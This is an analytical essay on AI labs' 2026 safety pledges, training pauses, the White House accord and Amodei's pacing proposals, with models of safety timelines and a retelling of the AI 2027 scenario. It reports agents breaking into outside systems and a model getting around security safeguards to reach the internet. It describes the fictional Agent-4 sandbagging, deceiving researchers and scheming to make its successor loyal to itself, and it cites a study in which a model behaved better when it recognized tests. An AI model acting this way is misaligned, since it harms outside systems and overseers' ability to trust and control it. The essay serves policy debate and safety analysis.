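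In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the compute it had secured so far on aligning superintelligent AI, spread over four years. The work went to the team that Aschenbrenner had joined, which OpenAI later broke up. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got that much compute and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. By then both team leaders had resigned, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had been struggling for compute.

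The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the compute OpenAI had in mid-2023. If the company's total compute tripled every year, the promised amount would be about 7% of the total a year later and less than 1% by mid-2026.

Several labs promised to stop work under certain conditions. In its 2023 safety policy, Anthropic committed to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures couldn't keep up. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they would set themselves.

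Labs have since weakened some of these promises. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it might adjust its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Time reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause on its own. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of a catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that making such commitments alone made little sense while competitors pressed on.

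Anthropic's new condition applies Aschenbrenner's argument to a company, since it assumes that only a lab in the lead is in a position to wait. Anthropic can also easily avoid the condition, because its own leaders decide whether the company is ahead.

### Calls and pauses from June to September

In a post on June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for a way for governments and leading labs to slow or pause frontier development together. According to Quartz (2026), Jack Clark, one of the company's founders, and Marina Favaro, who leads its research institute, wrote the post. They warned that AI systems might soon be able to design their own successors. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that Anthropic offered few specifics but thought a pause would hold only if the leading labs took part and could credibly show that they had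 slowed. Anthropic loosely modeled the idea on arms control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles.

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine that he didn't think this was a genuine call to slow down. A personal blog post, *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026), pointed out that a pause would be convenient for a company whose billions in revenue would keep coming in. The proposal didn't require Anthropic to do anything until its competitors agreed. OpenAI asked for less that week, proposing a federal framework under which the government would test the most capable models and monitor progress toward recursive self-improvement (Invezz, *Recursive self-improvement*, 2026). The framework would have added oversight without necessarily slowing any lab.

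OpenAI slowed down in July after its agents broke into Hugging Face and other outside systems. Altman said the break-in had forced the company to pause its model training. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* describes the pause more narrowly, as covering parts of its frontier development. Either way, the pause delayed capability research, not just a product.

"Pacing the Frontier", a petition that more than 1,200 AI company employees signed the same month, had some support from management. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed it, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

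On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which made large gains in science, coding and cybersecurity. Three days later its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He added that he expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the labs had shared safety standards (quoted at more length in Sloan, 2026, *Pacing consensus*). On September 8, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model stronger than Astra had proved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

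Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned that week and accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported him. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said the company didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, though he believed it was trying its best.

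Amodei published his essay on pacing on September 12. Parekh writes that Altman, Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dissented. Agreeing didn't commit them to much. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing did not mean stopping.

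In September, OpenAI again delayed training its most powerful models, this time after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet (Lotz, 2026). OpenAI also canceled a model release that month over safety concerns. Lotz's article, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic have acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

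OpenAI's two training pauses were sacrifices for a company with a close rival, but it made them only after something had gone wrong. The leader Aschenbrenner describes would stop before a dangerous system existed, while it still had time to choose. A lab that waits for its models to misbehave may find out too late that it should have paused, and it may resume as soon as it has fixed that one fault.

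OpenAI's lobbying also fits poorly with its public position. Alex Bores, a New York legislator who wants stricter AI rules, accused the company of trying to weaken or defeat mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. Altman had supported independent auditors in principle, but a company can keep more control if it chooses its own auditor than if the law requires it to accept one.

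### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's xAI signed a short agreement at the White House. The same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence," which he now prefers for AI in general.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control that companies training frontier models should set up. The companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside evaluator should each check that these controls work. A board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and see that the company fixes any problems.

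The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord creates no new legal requirements, though it says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves.

None of the four layers limits how fast a lab trains models or how much compute it puts into research. A board committee could order a delay after reading a worrying audit, but it could have done that without the accord. The New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, OpenAI's main problem was that nobody had to act on the warnings. Reports to a board committee might help, provided the board is more cautious than the executives.

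The regular meetings could be more useful, because fear of antitrust law had kept the labs from discussing a slowdown. But a voluntary accord doesn't change the law, and only 11 days earlier four customers had sued the labs over an alleged agreement to slow down.

The signers disagreed about what came next. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were accepting responsibility thanks to Trump's leadership (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies rather than regulate them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). The same day, OpenAI launched products that would let its AI work more independently, including a new personal assistant.

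The government has been more willing to intervene over specific dangers. When Anthropic revealed in April how well Claude Mythos could find security flaws, the administration took on what Axios called an unprecedented role as industry gatekeeper. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, after both companies found weaknesses in some of the methods that protect the internet. On December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings, but they did not announce a pause.

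If the report is right, a federal agency was willing to ask labs to stop research when the results could help America's enemies. This aim differs from keeping AI under human control. An agency that wants to keep a discovery from enemies may be glad for the research to continue in secret, and the Times reported that this agency was willing to let a small team keep working in coordination with it.

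### Evaluators inside the labs

Embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's September plan that has progressed furthest. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture access similar to that of employees. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The four organizations can publish their findings independently, though OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

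Using its access to Anthropic, METR estimated in November that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The estimate covers only tasks with a clear goal and a way to tell whether the model has reached it, such as making a program run faster. It may not apply to less clearly defined work, such as deciding which research questions are worth asking.

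METR also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration, so the evaluators were willing to embarrass the company that gave them access. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it might help other developers speed up. This may be a good reason to keep the details from competitors, but it means the public can't check the most important finding about the lab's pace.

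On November 10, Anthropic told investors that it had reached the threshold its safety policy sets for AI-accelerated progress. It said it based this on what it expected from future models, not what it had seen from current ones. It did not announce a delay to its training until November 30.

### Amodei's speed limit

The law that Amodei outlined on November 30, in the second part of his essay on pacing, would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Parekh lists its terms. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started to train a frontier model or use one internally. The government or licensed outside organizations could block training as well as releases. Companies would have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. A company whose models reached certain levels of capability couldn't train or deploy them without matching improvements in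 safety and security.

Johnson reports that Amodei considered two ways to pace development: limiting the compute labs use for AI research, and holding back models until their safeguards are good enough. He prefers the second because it rewards labs for improving their safety. A lab waiting for approval can resume as soon as it solves a safety problem, whereas solving one wouldn't let it go any faster under a fixed compute limit. The risk is that a lab with billions of dollars at stake will press whoever judges its safeguards to be lenient.

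He also wants states to be free to pass stronger rules than Congress does. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, he writes that AI companies should remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, even if they comply with the new law. This partly answers Bessent, who had accused the labs of asking the government to relieve them of liability.

The newest idea is a waiting period. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic will begin with 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). During that time, Anthropic won't use a new model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it can still use the model for safety and security work. The waiting period corrects a weakness in the release checkpoints that Amodei proposed in September, because it applies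 inside the lab, where the acceleration happens.

The wait sets a lab back by fewer days than it lasts, since the lab can still use its previous model. If a new model makes research faster by a fraction *g*, the work a lab does during a wait of *w* days would have taken *w*/(1 + *g*) days with the new model, so the wait sets the lab back by *wg*/(1 + *g*) days.

| How much faster the new model makes research | Setback from a 14-day wait | Setback from a 60-day wait | Setback from a 90-day wait |
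|---|---|---|---|
| 19% | 2 days | 10 days | 14 days |
| 50% | 5 days | 20 days | 30 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 200% | 9 days | 40 days | 60 days |

If four new models in one year contributed equally to a doubling of research speed, each would make research about 19% faster. Anthropic's 14-day wait would then set the company back by only about nine days over the year. The wait Amodei recommends for the law would set each lab back by about 38 to 57 days.

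The rule sensibly sets a lab back further when its new model is more powerful, but never by more than the wait itself. If a model made research ten times as fast, a 14-day wait would hold the lab back by less than two weeks, and the explosion would begin when the wait ended. The wait mainly gives people time to examine a model before it starts work on its successor. A lab could also avoid the rule by improving its models in many small steps, none big enough to count as advancing the frontier.

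### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic also postponed the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. Amodei wrote that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay, and that Anthropic would extend it if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

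Anthropic's delay is closer than OpenAI's pauses to what Aschenbrenner had in mind, because Anthropic acted before anything went wrong. But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026) points out that the delay covers only one model's pretraining, not all of the company's research and development. Even if Anthropic had stopped all capability research for six weeks, a company progressing at 1.9 times its earlier speed would still average about 1.7 times the earlier speed over the year.

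Some of Anthropic's other steps may slow research for longer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company has moved dozens of technical staff, mostly from teams that build its models, to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. It is moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. If these people are hard to replace, moving them could reduce the company's capability research more than the six-week delay does. Security work also addresses one of the ways a national lead can disappear. Anthropic says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

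The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse. Separately, it limited its own employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Unlike the pause in releases, this limit may have slowed research, because a model can't help much with building its successor if few researchers can use it.

Anthropic has published figures on staff and security fixes, but not on the share of its compute that goes to safety. In his September essay, Amodei says only that the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to studying, addressing and informing the public about AI's risks. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether the people Anthropic moved have the chips to do their new jobs. The figure matters because a team can have staff and still lack compute, as OpenAI's alignment team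 did after 2023 despite a public promise.

Parekh notes that Amodei describes the steps as experiments rather than permanent commitments. That is understandable for a rule nobody has tried, but it means Anthropic can drop the waiting period if a competitor gets ahead.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9%, to $106.45, on the day it announced the delay (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). This is weak evidence that investors welcome caution, because rumors of a breakthrough in breaking encryption had been spreading over the weekend and may have made Anthropic look further ahead. But it does show that a lab can announce a short delay soon after going public without its share price falling immediately.

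Safety campaigners had been much less friendly to Anthropic. More than 100 people protested outside its headquarters on the day it went public, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement. A few days earlier, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had declared Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. Mowshowitz says Anthropic sometimes, but not always, does the right thing against its own interests, and that even the standard it wants other labs to match is far too low.

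### OpenAI's limits on superintelligence

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposals later on November 30. They want limits, which would change over time, on how smart superintelligence can become compared with people. They also want labs to show that their safeguards are sufficient before going beyond each new level of capability.

Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That may be too harsh, since requiring a lab to prove that its safeguards work could delay a model for months. Whether it would depends on where the thresholds are and who decides that a lab has met them. Altman and Brockman also write in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Their essay supports conditions on progress much more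 clearly than it supports a slower pace now.

### How fast the labs were moving

The releases continued through the autumn. OpenAI followed GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Claude Fable 5.2 in November. Both companies had called for the industry to slow down, and each could fairly say that competition from the other left it little choice but to keep releasing models.

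The labs were also still trying to automate their research. On September 6, the day Pachocki published his warning, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A lab can pursue this goal and still support pacing if it plans to build it carefully, but a public deadline gives its staff a reason to hurry.

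Google DeepMind's reports are harder to interpret. In October, the company said that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress, and that people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes. On November 29, however, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. The two statements may refer to different periods or kinds of progress. Both come from the company itself, unlike METR's estimate for Anthropic. Hassabis had supported Amodei's call in September, but the training delays of 2026 described here were all at OpenAI and Anthropic.

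On November 24, Axios reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release the strongest of them. These models had been hard to control in tests. Some employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

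Keeping such a model inside the company would stop criminals from using it and make it harder for Chinese labs to distill. But it wouldn't slow the research, and Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. If the model helps build its successor, the gap between what the labs have and what the public knows they have will keep growing. A country could then appear to be slowing down because its companies were releasing fewer products, even though its research was moving faster than ever.

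### What the lead over China had to do with it

The table sorts the main steps by what they slowed and by how the American lead over China entered into them.

| Step | What it slowed | Part played by the lead over China |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's training pauses, July and September | Training of frontier models | None reported; security failures prompted both |
| OpenAI's canceled release, September | A release | None reported; safety concerns prompted it |
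| White House Accord | Nothing directly | Not part of the four layers |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing directly | Not a condition |
| Anthropic's pause in general releases | Releases | None reported; weak misuse detection prompted it |
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Pretraining of one model | Amodei cited it to show how costly the delay was |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Research, by perhaps two days per model | Amodei argues that the country can afford precautions |

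Officials used China as a reason to refuse a pause. Four days before Amodei's September essay, Bessent said the United States couldn't pause because the Chinese wouldn't, and that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters". Altman and Brockman make a milder version of this argument, writing that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems.

In the same essay, Amodei rejects a complete halt, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He says American labs are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, which makes a six-week delay a serious loss. But he also thinks the lead is long enough to allow moderate pacing.

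Anthropic's six-week delay equals about 12% to 23% of a lead of six to 12 months. But it reduced the national lead by that much only if every other leading American lab was at least six weeks behind Anthropic or also waited.

Anthropic's own position probably had more to do with its decision. In September, Karpf (2026) judged in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the AI race and had been profitable for two consecutive quarters. The February version of Anthropic's safety policy made being ahead of other labs a condition for delaying development, and the company delayed its next model when that condition seemed to hold. This is some evidence that a company with a lead will use part of it for safety. Anthropic used about six weeks of its lead, and its waiting period was less than a quarter as long as the shortest one its chief executive recommends for everyone.

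## How much safety extra time buys

Anthropic postponed its next training run by six weeks to give its safety work time to catch up. Whether six weeks is enough to matter depends on how quickly research makes AI safer. Some people who have thought about this see no need for a delay, and others want one that lasts many years.

### What researchers could do with the time

Labs can do much of the work that people want from a slowdown without slowing down.

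| Work | What it mainly needs | What a slower frontier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Studying current models for misalignment | Researchers with access to the models | Results arrive before the lab trains the next model |
| Monitoring AI agents | Software, compute, people to follow up alerts | The monitoring models fall less far behind the models they watch |
| Protecting model weights | Money, security staff, secure buildings | Protection is ready before the lab has something more valuable to steal |
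| Alignment research by people | Compute and skilled staff | Time for experiments that depend on earlier results |
| Alignment research by AI systems | Compute, and AI that is both capable and trustworthy | Time for people to check the results |

Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" of insight into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. A lab can study these models while training new ones. But if it trains a much stronger model every few months, its researchers may still be explaining one model's faults when their colleagues start using the next.

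More compute lets a team run more experiments at once, but it helps less when each experiment depends on the result of the last one. Security is easier for a lab to buy, although secure buildings and hardware take time to set up.

Safety research could go faster if AI systems did it. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, argues that safety progress takes time and that automated alignment research helps a lot. It also treats restraint as a separate requirement, because even fast research may not finish before the next model arrives.

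A lab that relies on AI models to do safety research has a difficult choice about when to slow down. The best time for a long delay is probably after the models are capable enough to contribute substantially but before they can sabotage the work without anyone noticing.

### From no delay to many years

Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Models couldn't yet act coherently as agents or deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

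Dario Amodei remained skeptical for some time. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he wrote of AI progress, "We can't stop the bus, but we can steer it." In the interview *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he looked for safety measures that would slow AI only a little or not at all. By September 2026, he thought an extra year or two of alignment work before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

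The measures he has proposed since then would provide much less than that. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), the forecaster Eli Lifland estimated how much each would delay two milestones.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 60- to 90-day wait before using each new model for capability research | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
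| Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it lasts throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

These are medians with wide uncertainty, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Lifland also used his model to estimate that Anthropic's six-week training delay would push back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei's plan could still provide more time, because he would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially.

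Aschenbrenner's six months is an example of a delay that might be necessary, not an estimate of how long alignment will take. It would come during an intelligence explosion, when Situational Awareness predicts that AI systems will be doing most of the research. In six months, a huge number of automated researchers could achieve far more than the labs' present staff could, provided people could trust the results.

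Some researchers expect alignment to succeed without any delay. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in the 2023 essay *AI Is Easy to Control* that developers have much more control over an AI than anyone has over a person, because they can inspect and change every number inside it. If this is right, labs can correct most faults during normal training, and a pause would postpone the benefits of AI for little gain. However, researchers often can't tell what the numbers inside a model do, which is why the field of interpretability studies what models compute internally.

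Lifland thinks the risk will become very small only after "many years of slowdown". He doesn't believe researchers are a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI's help. No American lead is that long, so he wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have American labs resume as slowly as they could without losing.

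Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on language models at OpenAI, thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months. Christiano reportedly wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state, rather than for a set number of months.

The mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometers an hour. Häggström, who wants to stop the car, writes in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he first thought Amodei was proposing to slow to 50, but that a 14-day wait is more like slowing to 85.

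Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares take the most pessimistic view, that no lead of a realistic size would be long enough to make superintelligence safe. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone, and they call for a worldwide halt. They reason that researchers can test safety methods only on AI too weak to take over, and must then rely on those methods the first time they build AI that is strong enough, so a country that worked on safety for an extra year would still face the same risk.

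The disagreement is partly about whether labs can learn from their mistakes. Amodei thinks that careful choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems in practice, but doubts that good management and moderate caution will be enough for superintelligence. A year spent studying today's models is much less useful if the dangerous faults appear only in models that can hide them.

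### How the speed of safety research changes the answer

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the risk of a disaster is 20% if a country goes ahead without delay, and that safety work halves the risk every *h* months. After a delay of *t* months, the risk is 20% × 2^(−*t*/*h*).

| Time needed to halve the risk | 2-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay | 24-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
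| 2 months | 10% | 2.5% | 0.3% | Below 0.01% |
| 12 months | 17.8% | 14.1% | 10% | 5% |
| 5 years | 19.5% | 18.7% | 17.4% | 15.2% |

If the risk halves every two months, a two-month delay reduces it as much as a one-year delay would if it halved every 12 months. Reducing the risk to 1% would take about nine months of delay in the fastest case, more than four years in the middle case, and over 21 years in the slowest. The American lead of six to nine months that Wang estimated in November might be enough in the fastest case but not in the others.

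A leader that waits gives its rival time to catch up, so slow safety research does not always justify a longer delay. If each month of delay adds one percentage point of risk from a reckless rival getting ahead, the leader should wait only as long as each month of safety work removes more than one point.

The leader should wait about five and a half months if the risk halves every two months, and about two and a half months if it halves every 12. If the risk takes five years to halve, the leader should not wait, because even the first month of work removes only about a quarter of a percentage point.

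The people most pessimistic about alignment may put so much weight on an agreement with China because they think a delay has to be long, and a long delay is worthwhile only if waiting adds little risk. If an agreement reduced that added risk to a tenth of a percentage point a month, the leader should wait about six years, even if the risk from misalignment took five years to halve.

Real research won't reduce risk this smoothly. A breakthrough might remove most of the risk in a week, or a team might spend a year on a method that fails. The halving time can also change. Amodei's change of mind implies that it was very long in 2023 and is much shorter now that researchers have suitable models to study. Automated research could shorten it further.

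### The two endings of *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) imagine in detail how a country might decide whether to spend its lead on safety or on further speed. Their scenario follows OpenBrain, a fictional American lab, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain has about 20% of the world's AI compute, American companies together have 70%, and China has 10%. In mid-2026 DeepCent is about six months behind. China then steals the weights of one of OpenBrain's models, and by August 2027 the gap is two months.

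The following month OpenBrain has Agent-4, an AI that is better than any human at AI research and is secretly misaligned. About 300,000 copies of it work at 50 times human speed and make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

OpenBrain's researchers find only indirect evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them. When they add random noise to Agent-4, it gets better at some alignment tasks, as if the noise had disrupted an effort to do them badly. Tools meant to detect deception inside the model also keep flagging it, but they are known for false positives. The researchers write a memo urging the company to stop using Agent-4, and somebody leaks it to the press.

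In *AI 2027*, a committee of company leaders and government officials decides whether to slow down. Worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that an AI takeover is a serious possibility. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that DeepCent is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests a compromise that would let the company continue at almost full speed. The committee members would lose a lot of power if they slowed down.

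In the race ending, OpenBrain continues. The government deploys OpenBrain's AI throughout the military and the rest of the state, while the AI cites competition with China to argue for more control. Once it has enough robots to do without people, it kills everyone with a biological weapon.

In the other ending, public pressure and the committee's own fears produce a 6–4 vote to slow down. The table follows what happens next.

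| Date | What OpenBrain does | Position against DeepCent |
|---|---|---|
| October 2027 | Shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, a weaker model | Starts two months ahead |
| November 2027 | Gets most of the compute of five American rivals | Lead shrinking |
| December 2027 | Continues alignment work while talks with China fail | Level in capability, five times the compute |
| January 2028 | Has Safer-2, which is aligned and easier to understand | Still has far more compute |
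| February 2028 | Has Safer-3, which makes research 200 times as fast | Slightly ahead of DeepCent's 150 times |
| April 2028 | Has Safer-4, a superintelligence | Ahead, with DeepCent close behind |

OpenBrain first brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which multiplies its expertise by five. They question isolated copies of Agent-4 saved in different weeks. The copies can't coordinate their answers, so their lies contradict each other. The team learns that Agent-4 had largely worked out how to read a model's internal reasoning and had hidden this so that it could make the next AI loyal to itself.

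The researchers then train Safer-1 to reason in ordinary English, and avoid rewarding it for making its reasoning look good. As a result, Safer-1 makes research only 20 times as fast as people could alone, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its plans. The researchers compare how different kinds of training change its reasoning, and find a method that gives Safer-2 the right goals.

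This is possible more because of compute than because of the lead. The two-month lead is gone by December, and OpenBrain recovers only because the government has used the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct private industry, to raise the lab's share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%. This supports Parrack's view that the American lead in chips could outlast its lead in models.

The team also solves alignment quickly. It has an aligned model about three months after the vote, because AI systems do all the coding and most of the thinking. *AI 2027* estimates that hundreds of the best human researchers would need many years to do the same work. For alignment to go this fast, the halving time in the invented example would have to be a few weeks or months. If it were a year, the same committee could vote to slow down and still build a misaligned superintelligence in April.

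The slowdown also delays superintelligence by only four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. When Safer-4 is ready, some of the alignment researchers beg for more time because the AI systems wrote most of the tests indicating that it is safe. OpenBrain refuses because DeepCent is so close.

American caution does not make the Chinese system safe either. DeepCent's leaders suspect that their AI is misaligned, but they can't slow down without falling further behind, so they choose a quick fix that fails. The American AI eventually makes a deal with the Chinese one. Ordinary people survive, but the committee that controls the American AI has enormous power over their future.

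### What the authors have since changed

AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and consultations with more than 100 people, but it describes much of its content as guesswork. It presents the race ending, which was written first, as the most plausible course of events. The slowdown ending was an attempt to find the likeliest way for people to stay in control from the same starting point. The scenario favors slowing down over racing but doesn't recommend the slowdown ending as a plan, so that ending's success is weak evidence that a short lead would be enough.

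They also never claimed to know the date. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI, while their median forecasts were somewhat later. Their forecasts have moved several times since then.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the estimate to 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a lab's human programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

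The largest revision followed METR's report on Anthropic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The scenario had placed that speedup five months later. All of them now expect an AI that can fully replace human AI researchers in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slows down. They also judge that companies are "not on track" to align it.

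### How fast alignment is improving

That last judgment is hard to check, because alignment has no equivalent of METR's estimate for capabilities. Researchers can count how often a model misbehaves in tests, but a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research published an experiment in which they trained OpenAI's o3 model to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. In their tests, this one new training method reduced the share of cases in which the model secretly broke rules or withheld information from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained model also recognized more often that it was being tested, and the researchers found that this awareness made it behave better, so they couldn't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use.

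Events in 2026 give little reason to think that alignment has kept up with capabilities. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents show that the alignment methods in use by mid-2026 were not reliable enough for the models of that time. They don't measure the rate of progress, since labs now run far more agents on harder tasks than they did in 2025.

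Automation may also help capability research more than safety research. METR estimated the speed-up only for tasks with clear goals. Some safety work has clear goals, such as finding flaws in software, but deciding whether a model is honest when nobody can check its answers does not.

If AI made capability research 1.7 times as fast but didn't speed up alignment research, labs would make a year's capability progress in about seven months. Safety researchers would then have about five months less to prepare for the same models, and a lab would have to delay those models by five months just to restore that time.
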